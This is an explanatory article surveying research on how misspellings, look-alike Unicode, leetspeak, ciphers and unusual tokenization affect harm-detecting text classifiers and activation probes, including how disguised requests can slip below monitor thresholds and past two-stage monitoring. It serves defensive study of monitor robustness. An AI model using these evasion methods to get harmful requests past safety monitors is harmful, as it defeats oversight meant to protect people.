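# Misspelled and encoded text as a test of harm-detecting classifiers and activation probes

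## What do these monitors read, and what counts as a change of spelling?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training can fail, so some developers also run a second program, called a monitor, that scores each request or reply for harm. Some monitors read the text of the conversation, while others read the numbers that the language model computes internally as it processes that text.

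Both kinds of monitor learn from examples, which may be more neatly spelled than what people type. Over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or grammatical noise, according to a 2024 estimate cited in *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026). Misspelling can also be deliberate. The question here is whether altered spelling can hide a harmful request from a monitor, especially one that reads the model's internal numbers, while the model still understands what the user wants.

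### From characters to a score

A computer stores the sentence "What is the capital of France?" as a row of characters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the row into tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary and often only part of a word. Every token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. The model never receives the letters. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 tokenizers whose vocabularies range from 259 entries to more than 256,000. Most tokenizers give a common word its own token and build rarer words out of several tokens.

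The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, using information from earlier positions. The vector at one position and one layer is called an activation. In Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. If the tokenizer splits the sentence about France into seven tokens (six words and a question mark), the model computes 7 × 32 = 224 activations before it starts its answer.

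A probe is a small classifier trained on such activations. The simplest kind computes

score = *w*·*x* + *b*

where *x* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The product *w*·*x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With three numbers in place of 4,096, suppose that *x* = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), *w* = (2, 1, −1) and *b* = −0.5. The score is 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1.6. If the threshold is 0, the request passes. Training consists of finding the *w* and *b* that best separate harmful examples from benign ones.

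A probe's designer must also choose its readout position, the token position or positions whose activations the probe reads. Many probes read only the last token of the user's message, since no earlier position can reflect the whole request. Others combine all positions, for instance by averaging the activations or taking the highest score at any position.

### What one wrong letter does

A spelling mistake can change which token the model receives. "Week" and "weak" are both whole tokens, so confusing them replaces one vector with another. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of their 14 models no longer picked the right answer.

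Perhaps more often, a misspelling changes the number of tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", a single token. Adding one letter makes it "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg", neither of which is related to youth. The split also depends on the tokenizer. "Doctor" misspelled as "doctro" becomes "doct" and "ro" with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but "do", "ct" and "ro" with Llama 3.2's.

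A typing error can both put wrong letters in a word and split the word in an unfamiliar place. To separate these effects, Tsuji and colleagues added a control in which "young" is spelled correctly but still split into two tokens, "y" and "oung". When David and colleagues measured activations, they used only typing errors that leave the number of tokens unchanged, but their tests of probes mix both effects.

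When David and colleagues typed "Crance" for "France" in a question to Llama-3.1-8B, the model replied that the user probably meant France and gave Paris as the answer. But the misspelling had turned the activation at the end of the user's message by 44.2 degrees, while activations for two different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart on average at that position. If the vector keeps its length, as it roughly did for the typing errors they measured, a 44.2-degree turn moves its tip by 2 sin(22.1°) times that length, or about three quarters of it. A probe's score changes by *w*·(*x*′ − *x*), where *x*′ is the new activation, so the score changes a lot if the movement is along *w* and hardly at all if it is at right angles to *w*.

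### Three kinds of monitor

A text classifier reads the request with its own model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) retrained some language models to output a score instead of text, and prompted other, unmodified models to judge whether a conversation was high-stakes, meaning that it could lead to significant harm. Because a text classifier has its own layers and often its own tokenizer, it may misread a spelling that the model it protects can read.

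A probe's only input is what the protected model has computed at the layer and position that the designer chose. In the "Crance" example, the model recovered the meaning even though the activation at the readout position had moved a long way, which suggests that a probe might miss something the model understands.

The third kind of monitor starts from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of papers on the inner workings of models, set out the premise: a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations, and it fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by making the directions almost perpendicular. A single activation therefore mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to unmix them. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) gives the usual form. The autoencoder turns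 an activation *x* into a much longer list *h*, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds an approximation of *x* as

*x̂* = *W*·*h* + *c*

where *c* is a constant vector. Each column of the matrix *W* is one learned direction, or feature, and the matching entry of *h* gives the strength of that feature in the activation. Researchers usually label a feature with a concept after looking at the texts that activate it.

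A monitor can watch a single feature or combine several. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a combined version, trained on 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so that the score depends on few features. The threshold is set using ordinary benign prompts, with the aim of flagging at most 5% of them. Altered prompts are not used to set it, so the design fairly tests how the monitor performs on unfamiliar spelling. Features have an advantage over raw activations because a person can inspect what drives the score. Researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread gave this as one reason for trying features on prompts about bioweapons.

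### Why developers want probes

Probes add little computation because they read activations the model already computes to answer. In a model the size of Llama 2-7B, a linear probe adds about 4,000 multiplications per token to roughly seven billion. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds about 25% more computation. The paper uses a figure of 0.1% for a linear probe, but only as an illustration, because the true number depends on confidential details. Its best linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the main model.

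Other teams report even larger savings. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes used about a millionth of the compute of medium-sized text classifiers with similar accuracy. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of Gemini models doing the same job. The two ratios aren't comparable because each team chose its own baseline classifiers. Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

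In practice, a probe may be only the first of two monitors. In the arrangement that Kramár and colleagues tested, a request with a low probe score passes, one with a high score counts as harmful, and a language model that uses more compute classifies the cases in between. Sending 8% of requests to the language model gave fewer errors than using either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. Spelling matters more in this arrangement, because a request never reaches the language model if misspelling or encoding pulls its probe score below the lower threshold. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same worry about any first stage that uses little compute.

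### Five families of change

| Family | Harmless example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "young" → "youneg" | A few characters, and usually the tokens |
| Look-alike or invisible Unicode characters | Latin "a" → Cyrillic "а" | The code of the character, but not its appearance |
| Deliberate respelling | "noob" → "n00b" | Letters become similar-looking digits or symbols |
| Ciphers and encodings | "SOS" → "··· −−− ···" | The whole text, which the reader must decode |
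| Unusual tokenization | "table" → "ta" + "ble" | Only the place where the tokenizer cuts |

Typing errors, look-alike characters and respellings are orthographic perturbations, which change the characters in a text but should leave its meaning recoverable. Tsuji and colleagues sort typing errors into inserted, deleted, substituted and reordered letters. Most typing errors are accidental, but users can also make them on purpose.

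Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many pairs of characters that look identical on a screen. It also contains characters with no width, which a writer can place inside a word. Using either kind changes the string that the tokenizer receives, but a human reader sees no difference.

People can read leetspeak, the best-known deliberate respelling, because characters such as "0" look like the letters they replace, but a tokenizer has no access to the shapes of characters. GPT-4's tokenizer splits digits into groups of up to three, so "1337", leetspeak for "leet", becomes "133" and "7". Leetspeak dates back to the bulletin boards of the 1980s, and one theory is that its users invented it to get past word filters.

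A cipher rewrites text by a rule, and a person or model must know or work out that rule to read the result. Cunningham and colleagues included requests in cipher in their training data, and their written policy also restricted teaching the model new ciphers.

Unusual tokenization changes how text is split into tokens but leaves the text itself untouched. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) contrasts the canonical split, which the tokenizer makes by default, with all other splits of the same string, down to one token per character. "Table" has four gaps between its letters, and each can be a token boundary or not, so there are at most 16 ways to split it. However the word is split, the model has to reassemble it in its layers, a process that Busigin and Pinter (2026) call detokenization in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. Someone typing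 into a chat window normally can't choose the split, so this family matters mainly where a user can feed token numbers to the model directly, as with a model running on the user's own machine.

### When a missed request matters

The monitor may catch or miss a disguised harmful request, and the model may or may not understand it, which gives four combinations. Evasion matters only when the monitor misses the request and the model still understands it.

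| | Model reads the request | Model fails to read it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reads it** | The monitor can stop the request, as intended | The monitor stops a request that would have come to nothing |
| **Monitor fails to read it** | **Dangerous: the request gets through and the model can act on it** | The request gets through, but the model cannot make sense of it |

An experiment that records only the monitor's score cannot distinguish the two cases in the bottom row. Altıntaş and colleagues trained small models of about one billion parameters and found that writing questions in decorative Unicode lettering reduced accuracy by 53% on average, relative to plain text. Swapping in look-alike letters reduced it by only 11%. A heavy disguise may therefore move a request into the harmless corner of the table.

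Ordinary typing errors do not seem to stop a model from understanding a request. David and colleagues gave three models 100 prompts, half of them harmful, each in one clean and two misspelled versions. A language model acting as judge found that the intent survived in 94.6% of the pairs. They also added about three typing errors per message to a much larger collection and ran a linear probe on it. At a strict threshold, the share of malicious messages that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. These results make it very likely that the model understands some harmful requests that the probe misses. They do not show how many, because the two measurements come from different sets of prompts. A model that understands a harmful request may also refuse it. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused a malicious request in the same words with and without typing errors.

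### Two ways to keep score

The "strict setting" above is the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. The experimenter sets the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags 1 benign request in 100, then measures the share of harmful requests it catches. The false-positive rate has to be low because most users are harmless. On a service with a million benign requests a day, even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms.

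AUROC, the other common measure, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no developer would use, it can stay high while the catch rate at a usable threshold drops. In the experiment with typing slips, AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the probe's misses rose from 2.6 to 14.6 in every 100 malicious messages.

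Even on clean text, a probe's AUROC can be much higher than its true-positive rate at 1% false positives. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports linear probes for 12 models with a mean AUROC of 0.982 and a mean true-positive rate of 79.7% at 1% false positives. On conversations unlike those in its training data, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at the same false-positive rate, while the best text classifier caught 55%. They concluded that neither their probes nor most of the text classifiers could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

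## How does a language model read misspelled or broken words?

A probe has a fair chance of recognising a misspelled request if the model has corrected the spelling, for example from "youneg" to "young", by the layer and position that the probe reads. If the correction happens later or at another position, the probe may get only fragments of the word. Most of the evidence comes from correctly spelled words split in an unusual place, which are easier to study than misspellings because researchers can compare the result with the model's own activation for the unsplit word.

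### From pieces to a word

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The first, attention, passes information from earlier token positions to later ones through several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. The second, a feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Information never moves from later positions to earlier ones, so a word's last token is the first position where the model can combine information from the whole word.

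Busigin and Pinter studied how the model gets from pieces to a word, mainly in Llama 2-7B. They collected 8,933 English words that its tokenizer normally turns into a single token, and forced each word into two tokens instead. To measure whether the model put the pieces back together, they defined a score called canonicity:

canonicity = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u* is the activation at the last piece of the split word, *v* is the activation of the same word as a single token, and |*u*| and |*v*| are their lengths. Both activations come from the second-to-last layer. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so a score of 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

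To test whether this geometric score reflects understanding, Busigin and Pinter compared it with the model's next-token predictions. The model's top prediction matched the one it made after the uncut word 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

When "advanced" is split into "ad" + "vanced", the model expects continuations such as "technology", just as it does after the whole word. When the split is "advance" + "d", it expects "raft" or "iet", because it seems to take the lone "d" for the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet". A human reader would probably find the second split easier, since it leaves a familiar word intact.

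### What attention and the feed-forward layer each do

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find out which part of the model reassembles split words. They ran the model on two split words, one that it reassembled well and one that it did not. They then copied the output of a single component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards that of the successful run. A score of 0% means the copy had no effect, and 100% means the failed run matched the successful one.

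In one set of pairs, the two words share their second piece. "Po" + "or" has a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" + "or" has 0.48. The last position starts with the same token in both runs, so any difference there must have come from the first piece, through attention. Copying the attention output of the model's second layer from the successful run into the other run closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other single component. It raised the average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful run itself. It also raised the share of top predictions that matched those after the uncut word from 3.5% to 27.6%.

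Busigin and Pinter also made the same swap between phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. This suggests that the result for split words isn't explained by attention passing information between ordinary words alone.

In the other set of pairs, the words share their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" (canonicity 0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). Attention therefore has almost the same information to pass on in both runs, and copying its output closed just 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the feed-forward layer that follows it closed about 53%. So attention carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward layer combines that signal with the last piece to form the word. Other components must also contribute, because copying the feed-forward output left nearly half of the gap open.

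Kaplan, Oren and colleagues had already proposed a similar sequence in *From Tokens to Words* (2024). They found that the last piece of a word attends strongly to the earlier pieces in the first two or three layers and very little after that. In their account, the feed-forward layers then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon", a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. To test this, they split the names of countries and asked Llama 2-7B for the capitals. The model answered 88% correctly. Accuracy fell to 41% when they deleted the few feed-forward outputs that carried the country's name, and to 74% when they deleted the same number at random.

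Busigin and Pinter agree about the order of the two steps but doubt that the second is a lookup. When they gradually increased the feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the jump they would expect from a lookup. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as soft, meaning that it blends several vectors into each word.

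*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model on any text, so its findings don't depend on the choice of test words. It found that the layer favours nearby tokens, and that some heads also favour tokens that belong together. For the piece "iens", for example, two heads give their highest score to "sap", as in "sapiens".

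### How soon the word is ready

In Llama 2-7B, the first three of 32 layers closed 80% of the gap for words split into two pieces. Words split into six pieces needed seven layers, as information moved through the middle pieces towards the last.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tried, which came from eight families and the newest of which, Gemma 2, dates from 2024. The number of layers needed varied with how a model keeps track of word order. Models with rotary position encoding, where attention works with the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten. They suggest that attention can easily pick out the previous token when it works with distances, but they have not tested this.

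When a word is spelled correctly, a probe in the middle layers should usually be able to detect the whole word at the position of its last piece. A probe that averages over all positions also includes the earlier pieces, which never contain the whole word. Splitting words into more pieces adds more of these incomplete positions to the average.

A probe may also be able to detect when reassembly has failed. Busigin and Pinter trained one on early activations to separate the best fifth of splits from the worst fifth. In Llama 2-7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in sentences. They suggest using such a probe to flag failures before the model finishes its reply. Real use would be harder than this test, which left out the middle 60% of splits.

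### Misspellings are harder than odd splits

The words Busigin and Pinter used were all spelled correctly, and each is normally a single token. Their experiments therefore don't show how a model repairs a misspelling or handles rare words and names that are always split into several tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues tested both less directly. For words that always take several tokens, they inserted the activation at the last token into a new prompt instructing Llama 2-7B to repeat the word. The model produced the right word 64% of the time with activations from the best layers, but for 22.6% of words, no layer worked. They take this as a hint that the model's inner lexicon lacks these words. But the test requires the model to reproduce an exact spelling from a single vector, and a model might fail at that and still represent the word's meaning well.

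To test misspellings, they took words that are normally single tokens and swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter or added one. They then checked whether the activation at the word's last piece was closer to the original word than to any other entry in the model's vocabulary. At the best layer, it was for about 40% of misspelled words, compared with more than 80% of words that were split but spelled correctly. At one or more layers, it was for 66% of misspelled words and 93.2% of split words.

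These numbers are surprisingly low, given that David and colleagues found that the intent survived in 94.6% of misspelled prompts. They used other models and a different measure, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a model can understand a message without restoring every misspelled word at that word's last piece, presumably with help from the rest of the sentence.

Tsuji and colleagues looked for signs of this. They gave models a definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, "cygnet", using only definitions that each model got right when the spelling was clean. One stray letter or digit in the most important word reduced accuracy from 100% to 86% in the version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and to 95% in the version with 27 billion. They then searched for neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward layers, that respond to misspelling in particular.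 They scored each neuron by

Δ = *s*(typo) − max(*s*(clean), *s*(split))

where *s* is the neuron's average activation on each version of the text. The split version is their control with correct spelling, so a neuron that reacts only to broken words gets no credit.

The highest-scoring neurons in Gemma 2 were often in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the late layers. All the models also had many in the middle layers, where, according to earlier research, models draw on the wider context. The attention heads that changed most in response to misspelling spread their attention over more tokens. If Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 do some of the repair in their late layers, a probe on a middle layer might read a misspelled request before the repair is complete.

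This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on splits. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off the typo neurons in the smallest Gemma 2, accuracy fell from 86% to 73% on misspelled definitions, but it also fell from 100% to 84% on clean ones, so the same neurons evidently matter for ordinary reading. They also note that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair an error from neurons that the error disrupts.

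### Meaning and spelling share a vector

Even when the model recovers a word completely, its activation contains more than the word's meaning. To predict the next token, the model also needs to track facts such as whether the word is plural or capitalized.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried to separate the two kinds of information in Llama 2-7B. They started from two groups of attention heads known from earlier work. Concept heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token heads copy its exact form. For each group, they built a matrix from the weights of 80 heads:

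*L* = sum of *O*·*V* over the heads in the group

*V* determines what a head takes from an activation, and *O* determines what it writes back. Multiplying an activation by *L* keeps the information this group of heads would copy and suppresses much of the rest.

They then tested the results on analogies. If activations represent meaning cleanly, Athens − Greece + China should land closer to Beijing than to any other word in the test. This arithmetic gave the right word 80% of the time with the concept matrix, compared with 47% with unmodified activations. The token matrix worked better for changes of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Neither matrix strictly confines activations to a smaller space, but reducing each one to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions did not worsen the results. The information about meaning therefore seems to occupy a fairly small part of the activation.

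A linear probe reads the whole activation. Suppose that *x* = *m* + *s*, where *m* is the part that represents meaning and *s* is everything else. The probe's score is then

*w*·*x* + *b* = *w*·*m* + *w*·*s* + *b*

A misspelling that leaves *m* unchanged can still change the score through *w*·*s*. The probe from the earlier example has *w* = (2, 1, −1) and *b* = −0.5, so a harmful request with *x* = (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) scores 1.1, above a threshold of 0. If only the third number in the activation depends on spelling, and a misspelling raises it to 1.8, the score drops to −0.3 and the request passes, although its meaning has not changed. A probe trained only on neatly spelled text could easily have such a weight, because the weight would not have caused errors on its training data.

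Training the probe on *L*·*x* instead of *x* might fix this. Feucht and colleagues did not test harm probes or misspelled words, so it's unclear how much this would help. Real activations don't divide as neatly as in the example, and a misspelling that the model only partly repairs will also change *m*.

### How much damage can a model read through?

Capable models keep most of their performance when the tokenizer splits correctly spelled text in unusual places. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks using randomly split text. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. When every character was a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Results for one language may not carry over to another, as the title of *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization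 across Languages* indicates.

Zheng and colleagues also found that models confuse odd splits with misspellings. Llama-3.1-8B repeated oddly split words correctly 92% of the time. But when they showed it a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word that was oddly split, it picked out the misspelled one only 55.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The version without chat training recognised the words about as well, yet models without chat training replied with gibberish to text split into characters. A nonsensical reply is therefore poor evidence that a model has failed to understand the input.

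Changing the characters themselves does far more damage. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, tested models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They added typing errors to the problems, shuffled the letters within words, or inserted invisible Unicode characters after every visible one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Qwen3-30B ran with its step-by-step "thinking" mode off, while DeepSeek-Reasoner reasons before it answers.

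| Text of the problem | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, normal tokens | 94.1 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| Clean, words split at random | 93.5 | 93.2 | not tested |
| Clean, one token per character | 91.4 | 88.3 | not tested |
| Letters shuffled in 30% of words | 71.6 | 79.8 | 91.9 |
| Letters shuffled in all words | 40.7 | 35.8 | 90.4 |
| Typing errors in 30% of words | 48.2 | 62.5 | 74.8 |
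| Typing errors in all words | 1.1 | 6.9 | 16.0 |
| One invisible character after each visible one | 43.4 | 10.0 | 88.5 |
| Three invisible characters after each visible one | 2.6 | 1.1 | 70.6 |

The typing errors here are much heavier than those people normally make. Each affected word gets a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion, which turns "world" into something like "w0adl". When Zhuo and colleagues made only one of these four changes per word, no type of change lowered accuracy by more than 40%. "All words" means all words of at least three letters, and the numbers in the problems stayed intact.

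For Qwen3-30B, splitting clean text into unusual tokens lowers accuracy by at most 2.7 points, while every change to the characters lowers it by more than 20. Shuffling letters lowers accuracy less than typing errors do, probably because the word keeps all its letters. But tokenization matters when it mixes noise with real letters. In a further test, Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter after each character. Accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two inserted letters, because the tokenizer often merged the inserted letter with a real one. When they forced one token per character, one inserted letter no longer lowered accuracy more than two.

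A maths problem is a strict test of reading damaged text, since misreading one word can make the answer wrong. A model might get the gist of a harmful request even when the text is too damaged for it to solve a maths problem. But a detailed technical request could depend on exact wording as much as a maths problem does, so these scores are only a rough guide to whether a model can understand damaged harmful requests.

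The results show that a disguise hides more from some models than from others. With every word shuffled, Qwen3-235B solved 71.6% of the problems and Qwen3-4B solved 7.1%, both with thinking mode off. This gap matters when a small text classifier guards a large model, because the large model may understand disguised text that the classifier can't.

A probe on the large model avoids this gap but can still miss whatever the model works out after the request has ended. When an invisible character followed each visible one, Qwen3-30B wrote a cleaned-up version of the problem in 67% of its answers, though only a third of these versions were accurate. When Zhuo and colleagues told the model to remove the noise first, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, so rewriting the text probably helps the model understand it. With shuffled letters in 30% of words, it solved 76.0% of problems when told to rewrite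 them and 68.8% when told not to. The instruction made hardly any difference with typing errors. A probe at the last token of the user's message reads the activations before any of this rewriting, whereas a monitor that reads the reply would see the cleaned-up version.

Zhuo and colleagues doubt that models decode such text letter by letter. In the rewritten problems, a word like "the" appeared as a single token, even after the researchers showed the model an example with one token per character. They conclude that the model recovers individual words inside its layers, and that rewriting mainly helps it understand the problem as a whole.

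Tests on more recent models use lighter damage. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks with typing errors, extra spaces, and split or merged words, among other changes. People and a language model checked a sample of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. On average, the most harmful change to the words reduced accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 9.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by roughly 2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Letting it reason step by step made it more accurate overall but hardly more robust. Its average loss from three kinds of change to the words shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

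Newer and larger models thus have only a small advantage when the text is lightly damaged. The losses of Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B differ by about three points. But on fully shuffled maths problems, DeepSeek-Reasoner beat Llama-3.1-70B by more than fifty points.

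## How did altered spelling defeat earlier text classifiers?

People misspelled words to get them past filters long before language models existed. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes this as a long-standing problem with email spammers, who misspell words slightly so that filters miss them but people can still read them. The simplest filter, a list of banned words, misses any spelling not on the list. Online platforms later added classifiers that learn from labelled examples. Such a classifier can weigh a whole message, but if its score depends mostly on a few words, respelling those words may still defeat it.

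### A toxicity score that hung on a few words

In 2017 Google and its sister organisation Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a comment is. Its developers trained it on millions of comments that panels of ten people had rated. The New York Times planned to use it to flag comments for human moderators.

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's own demonstration page. They tested versions with the insulting words slightly misspelled, for instance by doubling a letter, and versions with "not" added to the original phrase. The originals scored 85% on average, compared with 76% with "not" and 14% with altered spelling. A human reader would expect "not" to lower the score more, because it cancels the insult, while a doubled letter leaves it intact. Perspective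 apparently responded more to the presence of certain words than to the meaning of the sentence.

Hosseini and colleagues tested Perspective as an adaptive attacker would, changing the input in response to what the monitor caught. Because they used only nine phrases and kept trying alterations until the score dropped, their results can't be used to estimate how often this works. They noticed that random misspellings were somewhat less effective. An alteration that worked in one phrase also tended to work in others, so an attacker would not have to start again each time.

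*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) mentions a later update to Perspective's model. But *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that, when work on that paper began, Perspective had not improved significantly since the 2017 experiment.

### Why one letter was enough

Many classifiers of the 2010s had a fixed vocabulary of whole words and treated every other word as the same "unknown" token. Suppose such a classifier judges film reviews by adding up one weight per word, with +2 for "beautiful", −1 for "darkness" and 0 for unknown words. It scores "beautiful darkness" as +1, a favourable review, but misspelling the first word as "beuatiful" reduces that word's weight to 0 and the total to −1, an unfavourable review.

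BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, splits unfamiliar words into pieces, as current models do. The pieces preserve some of the word, which might help BERT handle misspellings better. Pruthi and colleagues tested this with classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Their program tried every permitted edit to a review until one changed the classifier's answer. It could swap two letters or drop, add or replace one, but it could not change short words or the first and last letters of a word. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each classifier still got right.

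| What the classifier reads | No edits | One edit per review | Two edits per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Single characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

A classifier's accuracy can fall below the 50% that guessing would give because the program altering the text needs only one edit that fools the classifier. But in a sample of 50 reviews that had fooled a classifier, 48 still conveyed the same opinion to a human reader.

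BERT was the most accurate classifier on clean text but fell below the whole-word classifier after a single edit. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of chances each design gives an attacker. A whole-word classifier treats almost every misspelling of "beautiful" the same way, so trying another one rarely changes the result. BERT splits each misspelling into different word pieces, and one of the many splits may mislead it. Current language models also read word pieces, so a probe on their activations could give an attacker just as many chances.

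### Correcting the text first

Pruthi and colleagues placed a second model in front of the classifier to recognise misspelled words. It predicts each intended word from the word's first letter, last letter and unordered inner letters, along with the rest of the sentence. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this input, so BERT's accuracy on swaps rose from 64.1% to 88.3%, the same as its accuracy on clean text with the recogniser in place. With all four kinds of edit allowed, accuracy after one edit rose from 45.8% to 75.0%. The recogniser lowered accuracy on clean reviews by two points. It lowered accuracy on paraphrase detection by five points because it also changed names that were spelled correctly.

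BERT's accuracy under attack was highest, at 75.0%, with a recogniser that knew 10,000 words and replaced any word it couldn't recognise with "a". Another version, which also consulted a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, misread fewer words (6.9% instead of 10.6%). But BERT's accuracy was slightly lower with this version, at 73.0%, probably because an attacker could make the recogniser produce more distinct outputs. Replacing unknown words with "a" seems a poor fit for a harm monitor, because the unknown word may be the one that makes the request harmful, and replacing it would hide it from the monitor.

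Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, gave the attacker much more freedom by allowing one edit in every word. Under this rule, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. That is too many to check for every sentence, so they designed a step that makes most versions identical before they reach the classifier.

Their method sorts the 100,000 most common English words into groups and replaces each word with the most common member of its group. A misspelling goes to the group of the most common word it could have come from. "Aut", for example, could be a slip for "at" or "aunt". If "at" and "aunt" share a group, the classifier receives the same input whichever word the writer meant. But if too many words share a group, the classifier can no longer tell them apart. Jones and colleagues chose the groups by approximately maximising

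Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Stab, for stability, is

Stab = −Σ *ρ*(*w*) · *n*(*w*)

where *ρ*(*w*) is how common the word *w* is and *n*(*w*) is the number of different groups in which its misspellings can end up. Fid, for fidelity, falls when several common words share a group. They set γ to 0.3, which worked best on film reviews.

For 66% of film reviews, these groups turned every permitted misspelling of the review into the same classifier input. Nearly all the other reviews had few enough possible inputs to test each one. Jones and colleagues could therefore calculate accuracy against the worst possible misspelling, without relying on a search that might miss it. The table gives averages over six language tasks, none of which is harm detection.

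| System | Clean text (%) | After a search for damaging edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT trained on altered text as well | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| Spelling corrector, then BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Word groups, then BERT | 76.1 | 73.4 |

The guaranteed figure for the word groups against every permitted misspelling is 71.3%. The corrector, a kind that Pruthi and colleagues had proposed, did far worse here than in their own test. This suggests that a repair can look good mainly because the test limits the attacker to one or two edits.

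Gaining this robustness lowered accuracy on clean text by ten points. That drop would probably be too large for a monitor that may wrongly flag only 1% of benign requests, if even a fraction of the new errors were false alarms. A method that uses context might lose less accuracy today, since Jones and colleagues encoded each word without looking at its neighbours.

### Letters that only look the same

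Spelling correctors are designed for ordinary letters. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) replaced letters at random with similar-looking characters, such as accented ones. Six people then tried to restore the original sentences. Even with 80% of the characters replaced, they got at least 93% of all characters right.

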